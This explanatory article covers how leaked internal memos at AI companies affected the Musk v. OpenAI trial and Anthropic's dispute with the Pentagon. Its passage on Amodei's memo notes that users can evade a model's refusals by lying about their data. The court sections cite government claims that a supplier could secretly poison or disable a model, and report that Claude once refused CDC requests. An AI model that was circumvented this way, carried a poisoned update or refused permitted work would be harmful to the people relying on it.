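# Leaked internal memos at AI companies and their effects on trust, negotiations and public accountability

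## How executives' internal messages become public

Executives at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta explain decisions to staff in emails, shared documents and posts on workplace chat systems such as Slack. Any such message is an internal memo, whatever its format. A leak is the disclosure of internal material to outsiders without the company's permission. In the past few years, a good number of these memos have reached the press, and some have later appeared in contract negotiations, court files and legislators' questions.

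The memos are often long, and franker than anything the same executive would put in a press release. This is partly because the companies are too large for a chief executive to win staff over in person (OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in 2026), and the decisions that upset staff, such as a military contract, a new investor or a change in the company's legal form, can come with little warning. The bigger reason is probably that staff can do something about a decision they dislike. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, pressure from employees and investors brought him back within five days. Good AI researchers can also find another job easily, and many of them care what their work is for. An executive who wants to keep them has to give real reasons, including ones that reflect badly on a rival, a customer or a government, because staff would see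 the careful language of a press release as evasive.

Once a memo is public, it reaches people its author was not addressing. These include competitors, legislators, lawyers with a case against the company, and parties negotiating with it, such as a government department or an investor. They look for different things. An investor may want to know whether the chief executive is reliable, while an opposing lawyer wants a sentence that contradicts what the company has told a court.

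### Four routes to publication

The most familiar route is a leak to a reporter. Someone with access copies the text and passes it on, usually on condition of anonymity. A leak of this kind made public what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told staff about the company's break with the Pentagon. Companies may fire people for leaking, as OpenAI did in October 2026.

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents that the other side's lawyers demand. A judge may unseal these documents, and anything a lawyer shows a jury in open court becomes public. No one inside the company has to leak them. An OpenAI executive's private diary became public this way in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

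In an authorised disclosure, the company or executive that wrote the message publishes it. On 29 November 2023, a week after Altman's return, OpenAI posted on its website the messages that he and the new board chair, Bret Taylor, had sent to staff that afternoon. The company chooses what to publish and when, so such a message is about as credible as a press release.

Some internal messages become public by accident. In September 2023 Microsoft supplied exhibits to a federal court for a case over its purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, and by mistake included unredacted files, which the court then posted online. Among them was a 2020 email in which Phil Spencer, the head of Microsoft's Xbox business, discussed buying Nintendo. Atkins (2026) reported a courtroom mistake in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*. Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document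 during his cross-examination on 30 April 2026, which inadvertently opened the way for potentially damaging evidence about his $97.4 billion takeover proposal, though that evidence concerned a bid and not a message to staff.

### The documents in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, put $38 million into it in its first years, and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had abandoned the charitable mission he had funded. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit arm as early as 2017, on condition that he control it, and left when the others refused.

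Private messages mattered so much in this case because, as Fortune (2026) explained, the judge and jurors had to decide whether Altman's and Brockman's communications with Musk around the founding had created a formal "charitable trust", and whether the two men had then violated it. Such a trust is roughly a binding promise to use gifts for a stated purpose. To show what people had meant by their promises, the lawyers sought their emails, notes and recollections. The court unsealed thousands of pages before the trial. Techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) listed among them parts of the depositions, or sworn pretrial interviews, of Altman, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, and two former OpenAI executives, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati.

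In 2023 Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, wrote a 52-page memo about Altman for the company's independent directors, who voted that November to remove Altman. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Sutskever about the memo under oath on 1 October 2025. Molo read out a line from the first page accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever agreed that this had been his view. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had already told the directors this in conversation, and one or more of them had then asked him to collect supporting screenshots.

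Sutskever testified at the trial in Oakland, California, on 11 May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty for the board, as Reuters reported in *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also said that after the dismissal he had changed course and signed a letter backing Altman's return, hoping to save OpenAI from ruin. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted Altman out, described the board's reasons in terms similar to the memo's. In testimony that Fortune (2026) quoted, she said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that concerned his honesty and his resistance to oversight.

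Musk's lawyers used all this to attack Altman's credibility as a witness. They cited eight people who had questioned his honesty, and jurors saw a 2022 memo in which Murati, then chief technology officer, criticised how he led the company. Altman answered under cross-examination, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

Brockman's notes were even more private, since they came from a personal journal that he presumably never expected a colleague or a judge to read. In an entry from November 2017, he acknowledged that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it was planning to become a benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) some months later. The Next Web called the entry the most damaging piece of evidence against OpenAI. In January 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to rule in its favour without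 a trial, but she refused and cited the entry in her ruling.

After a document surfaces in one lawsuit, a company may have to fight over it in another. Authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright in New York demanded the journal for their own case. Law360 reported that in early February OpenAI urged the judge there to reject the demand as a "severe invasion of privacy", even though the Musk case had already made excerpts public.

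The documents did not settle the case. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), written two weeks into the testimony, found no decisive evidence among them so far and quoted the judge's remark that the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe. The jurors never had to decide that, because on 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, they found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding as the court's own and dismissed Musk's claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The verdict form covered only the time limit (The Decoder, 2026), so the trial produced no finding on whether Brockman's journal or Sutskever's memo proves what Musk's lawyers said it did. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals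 court whose territory includes California.

The documents also had effects outside the courtroom that did not depend on the verdict. Texts between Altman and a former OpenAI executive became material for memes and parody songs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Semafor's technology editor concluded that "everybody lost", because the embarrassing emails, texts and diary entries fed public anger at AI. Potential investors were another audience, since OpenAI was heading towards a public share sale. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) included a comment that every institutional investor reading the transcript was privately assessing Altman's credibility before buying in. That is plausible, but it is a prediction and does not establish that any investor held back or asked for a lower price.

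### Why readers believe a leaked message, and where they go wrong

Readers tend to trust a leaked memo more than a press release, with some good reason. A company issues a press release to make outsiders think well of it. A memo's author is writing for staff, who can check much of it against what they see at work and will remember if it turns out to be false. Courts have long given extra weight to statements that hurt the person who made them, on the theory that people seldom invent things that discredit themselves. Brockman's entry hurt him in this way, and he was not writing it to impress an audience.

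A memo's secrecy is weak evidence that it shows what a company really thinks, though readers often assume it does. Companies also keep many documents private that are dull, outdated or wrong. And an executive who writes to several thousand people can hardly expect the message to stay secret. Some executives surely write memos expecting them to leak, so a memo that shows off its author's principles deserves more suspicion than a diary.

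Even an authentic text can mislead if the public sees only part of it. Most people who have heard of Sutskever's memo probably know one sentence from the first of its 52 pages, which an opposing lawyer selected and read aloud. From that sentence alone, they would not learn that Sutskever later signed a letter to bring Altman back. His signature should change how readers think he weighed Altman's conduct against the alternatives, but it does not show that the accusation was false, since he said he signed to try to save the company.

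Leakers also choose what to leak. A person who passes one memo to a reporter has usually seen others and not shared them. The motive could be conscience, a grudge, loyalty to one side in an internal fight or a wish to spoil a deal, and readers rarely learn which. A lawsuit offers some protection against this selectivity, because each party has an interest in producing whatever the other left out. Musk's lawyers had Brockman's journal from 2017, for example, and OpenAI's lawyers had Musk's demand for control from the same year. After a leak to the press, nobody has the same power to demand the remaining documents. The company can publish the full text if it is willing to confirm that the leaked part is real.

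Readers easily misjudge whom the writer of a leaked memo speaks for, as an episode at Google in 2023 shows. On 4 May, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published an internal Google document in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, on the site of the consulting firm SemiAnalysis. An anonymous person had shared the document on a public server on Discord, a chat platform. Patel and Ahmad wrote that they had verified its authenticity and that their only changes were to the formatting and the removal of links to internal pages. Fortune (2023) named the author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, whose text had circulated within Google since early April.

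Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", the investor Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. He thought Google had spent its time watching OpenAI while both lost ground to open-source AI models, which outsiders can run and modify themselves. One example was Meta's LLaMA, which had leaked to the public earlier that year.

Patel and Ahmad wrote above the text that it was the opinion of one employee, not the whole firm, and that they disagreed with it. But their headline put "Google" directly before "We Have No Moat", and some readers repeated the headline without the caveat. Yash, for instance, in a post on the technology forum Product Hunt titled *Google says they have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*, attributed the words to Google without mentioning that an engineer had written them, and asked what the real moat would be.

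The programmer and blogger Simon Willison responded more carefully on the day of publication. In *Leaked Google document*, Willison (2023) noted that the account of the document's source was vague, judged that the document looked real, and added that its analysis would stand on its own even if it were not. It is sensible to set the source aside when reading an argument about technology, which is right or wrong whoever makes it. But a reader who wants to know what a company intends to do must know who wrote the message and with what authority. A chief executive's memo is much closer to company policy than an engineer's essay, though chief executives sometimes think aloud or write in anger, and the company may later sign a contract that differs from the memo.

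## Anthropic's memo on its break with the Pentagon

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since that September, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and these two prohibitions became known as Anthropic's red lines. The limits existed only in the contract. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in one of the lawsuits that followed, that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the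 military used the model.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and agree to "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put such a term in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He thought Claude was too unreliable to run weapons without a human. He also thought Congress had written surveillance law before AI changed what a government could do with data on its citizens, so a promise to obey the law would still permit a good deal of surveillance. Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance" to agree on principles, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the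 Pentagon apart* (2026).

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which bars it from certain contracts. He also raised nearly the opposite possibility, calling Claude essential to national security and using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) recounted that by the last day, Pentagon officials were publicly attacking his character, while employees at rival AI labs were signing open letters supporting Anthropic's position.

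At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "radical left, woke company". A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. That night, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. A day earlier, Altman had told his staff that he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026).

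### What Amodei told his staff

Within a few hours of these announcements, Amodei posted a message of about 1,600 words on Slack for Anthropic's staff of more than 2,000. The full text came out on 4 March, the same day the technology news site The Information presented its scoop in the episode *TITV Breaking News* (2026).

Amodei spent much of the memo on OpenAI's deal. OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" and said that a "safety layer" would prevent abuses. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he told staff that in military settings such measures were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He argued that a model lacks the information to enforce the limits because it cannot tell whether a human will review its output before a weapon fires, whether the people in a dataset are Americans, or how the customer got the data. He added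 that users can often get round a refusal by lying about what the data are. He also argued that a contract gives little protection if it relies on the rule that a human must be involved in firing a weapon, because that rule is a Biden-era Pentagon policy that Hegseth could change on his own authority.

He was also scathing about Palantir, the defence software company through which Anthropic had served US agencies. Palantir had offered both AI companies a classifier, a program that would supposedly block certain uses. Amodei told staff that Palantir had taken Anthropic's problem to be some unhappy employees who needed placating. (A person who knew OpenAI's plans said that it was not working with Palantir on its Pentagon contract.)

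An outsider can assess most of these claims without trusting Amodei, because they concern how models and contracts work, but his charges against Altman were about motive and are much harder to check. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, quoted him calling OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and many of Altman's statements "straight up lies". NDTV's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Slams Sam Altman For 'Straight-Up Lies' In Pentagon Deal* reported that he also accused Altman of falsely posing as a peacemaker. Amodei thought Altman was trying to weaken public support for Anthropic so that the administration could punish it more easily. That is hard to reconcile with what Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's policy lead for national security, said at a conference on the day the memo came out. She said OpenAI was working to get the designation removed, though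 it could have lobbied for Anthropic and still been glad to take its contract.

Amodei then explained why he thought the government disliked Anthropic. He said the company had not donated to Trump, whereas OpenAI's Brockman and his wife had reportedly given $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums. He also said Anthropic had not offered Trump "dictator-style praise", as Altman had, and that it had supported AI regulation, told the truth about matters such as job losses, and kept to its red lines. Lin later ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Her ruling fits part of Amodei's account but does not support the idea that donations mattered. In a separate case, a federal appeals court attributed the exclusion to the contract term Anthropic had refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C.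 Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Amodei also wrote that, near the end of the negotiations, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase, about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Anthropic refused to delete it. The phrase matters because the government can buy large amounts of data about Americans from commercial sellers, and has often said that buying and analysing it is legal. Amodei told staff that this was the one line in the contract that exactly matched the use Anthropic feared most, and that the request had made the company very suspicious.

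A negotiator would be unlikely to choose to publish this, because it revealed how close the two sides were to agreement and what Anthropic suspected the Pentagon of planning. It also made the phrase harder to concede. Anthropic could not later drop it without 2,000 employees knowing exactly what their company had given up, and the public would wonder why if the Pentagon kept objecting to it.

The suspicion may have been too strong. Within four days of signing, OpenAI had renegotiated its contract, and Altman said the new wording prohibited deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. So the Pentagon was willing to agree to some wording on surveillance. But lawyers and OpenAI employees told the Financial Times that words such as "deliberate" would still allow surveillance that the government could call incidental. Anthropic's phrase may not have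 allowed this.

Amodei ended the memo by writing that the public and the media were not falling for Altman's account and saw Anthropic as the heroes. His main worry was that OpenAI's employees would believe it. He called them "sort of a gullible bunch" and attributed this to the kind of person the company attracts.

### The week after the memo

Amodei had some reason to expect the memo to stay private. Heath (2026), in *Dario's big leak*, noted that Amodei often writes long messages to employees which almost never leak, and found only one earlier leak, a note from the previous summer about investors in the Middle East. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, wrote that this memo would "no doubt leak", and traced Amodei's habit of thinking aloud on Slack to the company's early days as a small research group. They may both be right, since staff had been discreet for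 years but Anthropic had never before been in a public fight with the President.

The order of events over the following week matters a great deal for judging the leak's effects. Most of the dates below come from Lin's order. The others come from Amodei's public statement of 5 March, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), and from press reports, chiefly Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026).

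| Date (2026) | What happened | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friday 27 February | Trump and Hegseth post their orders. OpenAI announces its deal. Amodei writes the memo within a few hours. | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California; Amodei |
| Monday 2 March | Michael completes a four-page memorandum that calls Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
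| Tuesday 3 March | Hegseth makes the formal determination that Anthropic is a supply-chain risk. That evening Amodei tells a Morgan Stanley event that the two sides have more in common than they have differences. | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California; The Decoder |
| Wednesday 4 March | In the morning Michael emails Amodei that they are "very close". Anthropic receives the designation letter, which carries the previous day's date. The Information publishes the memo. | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California; The Information |
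| Thursday 5 March | Bloomberg reports that Amodei has resumed talks. Amodei apologises for the memo and says that Anthropic will go to court. Michael denies that any negotiation is active. | Bloomberg Law; Amodei; Axios |
| Friday 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days (Lin dates this order 5 March). | Bot Mutiny |

### What the leak can and cannot have caused

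The leak did not cause Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. Albergotti reported that the memo made the administration "furious" and egged officials on to carry out their threat to make the designation, but Hegseth announced it before Amodei wrote the memo and made it formal the day before The Information published the text. More than 2,000 people had the memo, so someone in the government could in principle have seen it before publication, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to suggest that officials knew of it when Hegseth made his determination.

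The mistake is understandable because the Pentagon confirmed the formal designation to reporters on 5 March, the day of Amodei's apology, so anyone following the news heard about the memo before the designation. Albergotti's sources could still be right that officials were angry. The anger might have affected how quickly they sent the letter, or ended a White House effort to calm the dispute, which Albergotti says was under way until the memo appeared.

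The case that the leak ended the contract talks rests mostly on timing. On the morning of 4 March, Michael thanked Amodei for a quick new draft and wrote, after going over it with the Pentagon's lawyers, "I think we are very close here". The memo came out after that, and on 5 March Michael posted on X that "there is no active @DeptofWar negotiation with @AnthropicAI". The emails between the two men that Lin described also end on 4 March.

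Reporters at the time mostly believed that the leak had done serious damage. Four at The Information wrote that the memo had "derailed talks with the Pentagon", though the publication had an interest in making its own scoop seem important. Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* reported that it had "put negotiations in jeopardy". On 5 March, Semafor reported more cautiously that the memo might hinder last-ditch talks.

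Some evidence points the other way. On the morning of 5 March in Washington, after the memo was public, Bloomberg reported that Amodei had resumed talks. Either the talks continued for some hours after the memo's publication or the report was already out of date. Michael's denial also followed a statement in which Amodei announced a legal challenge and, a few paragraphs later, called the recent conversations productive. Michael may have been reacting to the threat of a lawsuit, or may not have wanted the public to think the Pentagon was still bargaining with a company it had just labelled a security risk.

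The main difficulty is that Hegseth had already made the determination when Michael wrote "very close". One explanation is that the designation was a punishment that a deal could later have softened or undone. Lin leaned towards a similar view, describing the negotiation and the punishment as running on "parallel tracks". She thought it plausible that the government would quietly have made a deal after making an example of Anthropic. If so, a deal was still possible on 4 March, and the leak may well have prevented it.

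The other explanation is that Michael was drafting language his superior would never have approved. A person familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Axios that there was nothing to talk about unless Anthropic agreed to allow any lawful use, which it had refused to do for months. Many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei told the same reporters that the two sides had been "within inches of a deal". These people would know how close the drafts were, but they were much less able to judge whether Hegseth would sign.

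Other explanations for the failure of the talks have nothing to do with the memo. Almost everyone involved told Axios that the two sides would have reached an agreement without the personal clash between Hegseth and Amodei. Semafor's technology editor blamed Anthropic's investors for failing to back the company. The Next Web pointed out that Michael held stock in xAI, a rival of Anthropic, but he would hardly have sent the email of 4 March if he had been set on keeping Anthropic out. The Pentagon had also complained before the leak that Anthropic was taking the dispute to the press. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for its own public relations. An official who already believed that would have seen the memo as another example, even though Amodei had written it for his staff.

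The leak probably helped end the talks that week. It is much less likely to have kept Anthropic from signing a contract, because a contract would have required Hegseth to accept limits he had publicly called an attempt to seize a veto over the military.

### How investors, users and sympathisers reacted

Anthropic's investors were unhappy before they could have read the memo. Reuters reported on 3 March that some of them had contacted the Trump administration to try to calm the dispute. Amodei had been speaking to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were discussing possible solutions with Anthropic's executives. One person who knew of the discussions told Reuters that it was "an ego and diplomacy problem", according to The Decoder. The memo can only have strengthened that opinion of Amodei.

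The same investors recognised that Amodei could not just give in, because that would alienate employees and customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stand. Reports from that week mostly describe Anthropic's staff in this way, as people Amodei could not risk disappointing. The memo would probably have pleased many of them, since in it he told them that the company had kept its word when doing so was expensive, and gave them the clause as proof.

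Users had rallied to Anthropic too, but because of its public refusal. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, and admirers chalked encouraging messages outside the company's headquarters. Albergotti described the messages as part of a moment when Anthropic seemed to have the upper hand, which he said ended with the leak. Nobody has shown that users left because of the leak. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $19 billion at the time, up from $14 billion a few weeks earlier.

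Business customers who became alarmed did so because of the designation. More than a hundred contacted Anthropic to express fear or doubt about being associated with the company, and Lin attributed this to the government's actions.

The memo itself did its clearest damage among people who had been on Anthropic's side. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) reported a backlash from several people broadly sympathetic to the company, who pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's red lines. Those employees had taken some professional risk to support a competitor, and now read that its chief executive thought them gullible. The memo was a poor move even on Amodei's own terms, since he had written in it that he most wanted to win over OpenAI's staff.

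Goldman was more worried about safety. Governments were doing little to regulate AI, so the world was relying on the companies to regulate themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had at times tested each other's models before release, and she asked how much cooperation to expect from two leaders who plainly disliked each other. Her question is fair, though the leak mostly revealed existing hostility. Altman had recently called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest", and at a summit in India the two men had refused to hold hands for a group photograph.

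Some readers thought the memo was largely right. The law professor Kimberly Wehle defended several of its claims in a column for The Hill, a Washington newspaper, and argued that the US Constitution was no match for the power of AI.

### The argument over the apology

Amodei apologised for the post's tone in one paragraph of his 5 March statement. He wrote that Anthropic had not leaked the post or asked anyone else to, and that he had written it on a difficult day for the company, within hours of the two government posts and OpenAI's announcement. He added that the post did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and that it was now six days old and out of date.

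Amodei apologized for the memo's tone, which normally implies that the substance stands. But he also said that it did not reflect his considered views, which withdraws at least some of the substance, and he did not indicate which parts. Readers cannot tell whether he still thought that the Pentagon's request about bulk data was suspicious or that Altman had lied. He also did not mention the OpenAI employees he had insulted.

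Amodei told The Economist that the memo was an unpolished Slack message, written in the informal style he uses with employees. According to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei publicly apologizes for leaked internal memo* (2026), he had already apologised to his contacts at the Pentagon and was willing to speak to others in the administration.

The argument for apologising is practical. Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, wrote on the day of publication that Amodei's best hope might be a "full-throated apology", at least for the remark about praising Trump like a dictator. That remark gave Anthropic nothing it could use in a negotiation, and it insulted the one person who could overrule Hegseth. Anthropic also had a lot to lose, because it wanted to keep serving the military, which was using Claude in its operations in Iran that week, and it expected the full set of restrictions to cost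 it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

An apology also made it easier for officials who wanted to settle the dispute to argue for doing so. Gregory Allen, an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the government should put up with the insult. He thought Amodei had done something rare by persuading a generation of sceptical AI researchers to support defence work, whereas Google's staff had revolted over Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon AI programme. Allen thought that punishing Amodei over a leaked Slack post could cause a setback in Silicon Valley's relations with the military that would be hard to undo.

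Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* criticised Amodei's apology for the memo, mainly because the memo appeared to be accurate. Amodei had said that OpenAI's contract was weak, and OpenAI had then rewritten it to address many of his concerns. In the writer's view, he was apologising for a true description because it had displeased people who were trying to destroy his company, and offering them Claude at nominal cost in the same statement. The writer granted that each step was probably rational for Anthropic, but argued that the apology would harm everyone else by teaching other technology companies that refusing the government even a modest request ends in public grovelling.

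This is a good argument about the government's conduct, but it proves less about the apology. The rewritten contract supports what Amodei had said about the contract, but it does not support his claims about Altman's motives or justify calling OpenAI's employees gullible.

Another critique, Robo Rhythms' *Amodei’s Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake* (2026), argues that the apology was bad tactics because it let the Pentagon dismiss technical objections as an emotional outburst and won no concession in return. Part of the argument rests on the mistaken belief that the Pentagon read the apology and then designated Anthropic anyway. Hegseth had acted two days before the apology. But the Pentagon did concede nothing, and in June Hegseth refused Anthropic's request to reconsider.

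Amodei could probably have satisfied both sets of critics with little downside by apologising for the insults to Trump and OpenAI's staff while standing by his analysis of the contract. This would have annoyed the Pentagon, but the company was about to sue it anyway. The broad wording he chose was safer in the short run, but it gave opponents a reason to disregard the technical argument, which was the best part of the memo.

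### Relations with the government after March

Relations with the White House recovered within weeks, at least for a while. On 7 April, after briefing senior officials at several agencies, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, under which it would make a powerful new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity work. On 17 April Amodei went to the White House to discuss working together on Mythos, and Anthropic described the talks as productive and constructive. According to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy the model.

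Amodei's apology probably had little to do with these meetings. Some government officials had told Axios in March that they wanted Anthropic's technology for warfare and cyber defence, and its reporters predicted that the next generation of models would make a deal more urgent. The apology may have made the meetings less awkward, but the officials had a strong reason to hold them anyway.

Relations improved unevenly. At the start of July, Anthropic was only just recovering from another clash with the administration, over access to a restricted model, according to The Next Web. In September, Trump's allies sent the White House talking points about the oddities of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by calculation, and Amodei's part in it. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei to have White House dinner with Trump*, described a year in which relations repeatedly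 improved, then quickly soured. One senior official told them that some people had advised against Anthropic's first proposal for a meeting with the President because Amodei was "a little too weird" for him.

Trump nevertheless invited Amodei to a private dinner at the White House. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) confirmed the 27 September dinner, which was their first one-on-one meeting. Seven months earlier, Trump had called Amodei's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and Amodei had accused Altman of praising Trump as one would a dictator.

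The Pentagon did not follow the President's example. Two days before the dinner, the appeals court rejected Anthropic's challenge to its exclusion. ABC News' *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate* (2026) noted that the ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems.

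## How the courts treated the Pentagon memo

Anthropic sued the government on 9 March 2026, five days after The Information published Amodei's memo. By the end of September, two federal courts had reached opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon had excluded the company. The government had put the memo in evidence by then, but it seems to have had little effect on either ruling.

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. Section 3252 of the federal code on the armed forces covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged its designation under that section, and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted on social media, before Judge Lin in California. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk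 that "any person" may manipulate a product. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to petition the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, so the second case began there.

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped the government from carrying out its orders while the case went on, but on 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

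Amodei's memo had insulted people at OpenAI, but some of their colleagues still backed Anthropic in court. On 13 March, nine days after the memo came out, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief for the company in the D.C. Circuit. They filed again in April.

### How the memo became evidence

Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Amodei for the Pentagon, brought the memo into Lin's case. On 17 March he signed a declaration (a written statement under penalty of perjury) that defended the designation and cited The Information's article. The government included both in the administrative record, the file that is supposed to show what an agency relied on when it made a decision.

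The memo appealed to the government's side because it seemed to support Michael's argument that Anthropic was hostile to the Pentagon. In it, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, told staff that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "straight up lies". His apology had also confirmed that he wrote the memo, so the government had little need to prove that it was authentic.

The difficulty was the date, because courts generally judge an agency's decision by the reasons and evidence the agency had when it decided. Without that rule, an agency could punish a company first and look for reasons later. It would usually find some, because people tend to say hostile things about an agency that has just punished them.

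Officials may still explain their earlier reasoning more fully, and the government's lawyers said this was the purpose of Michael's declarations. For example, Michael wrote on 2 March that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military operations, and he could properly explain later what he meant. He was referring to a December meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. But an article published on 4 March cannot help explain Hegseth's reasoning on 3 March.

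Lin dealt with the memo in one paragraph of her 59-page order of 27 August. She noted that Hegseth's determination did not mention the memo, and that the government's own index dated the article to the day after the determination. Since nothing in the record suggested that officials had seen the memo earlier, she did not have to decide what it proved about Anthropic.

Lin did use another document from 4 March, the email in which Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Unlike the article, the email was not in the administrative record. Anthropic filed it, and Lin admitted it under an exception for evidence that an agency acted in bad faith, but she said she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

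I think it is reasonable to treat the two documents differently, though this may look like a double standard. Michael's email is evidence of whether he believed his own assessment, which he had completed two days earlier. Amodei's memo is evidence of what Amodei thought, which could have influenced Hegseth only if Hegseth knew about it.

### How the government's case came down to trust

Michael had mainly warned in his memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test every new version before anyone in the military uses it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary.

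Its explanation then changed. In the declaration that cited Amodei's memo, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he signed a second declaration that omitted this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect.

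Any AI supplier could in theory tamper with an update, so the government needed a reason to single out Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the only reason left was "trust". Lawfare likewise described the government's case as growing out of distrust of the company, including concern about undisclosed guardrails in its products.

The government gave several reasons for this distrust besides the contract dispute. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that anyone there had suspected malice. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny identified the operation as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president,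 Nicolás Maduro, citing press reports that Anthropic had submitted to the D.C. Circuit. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

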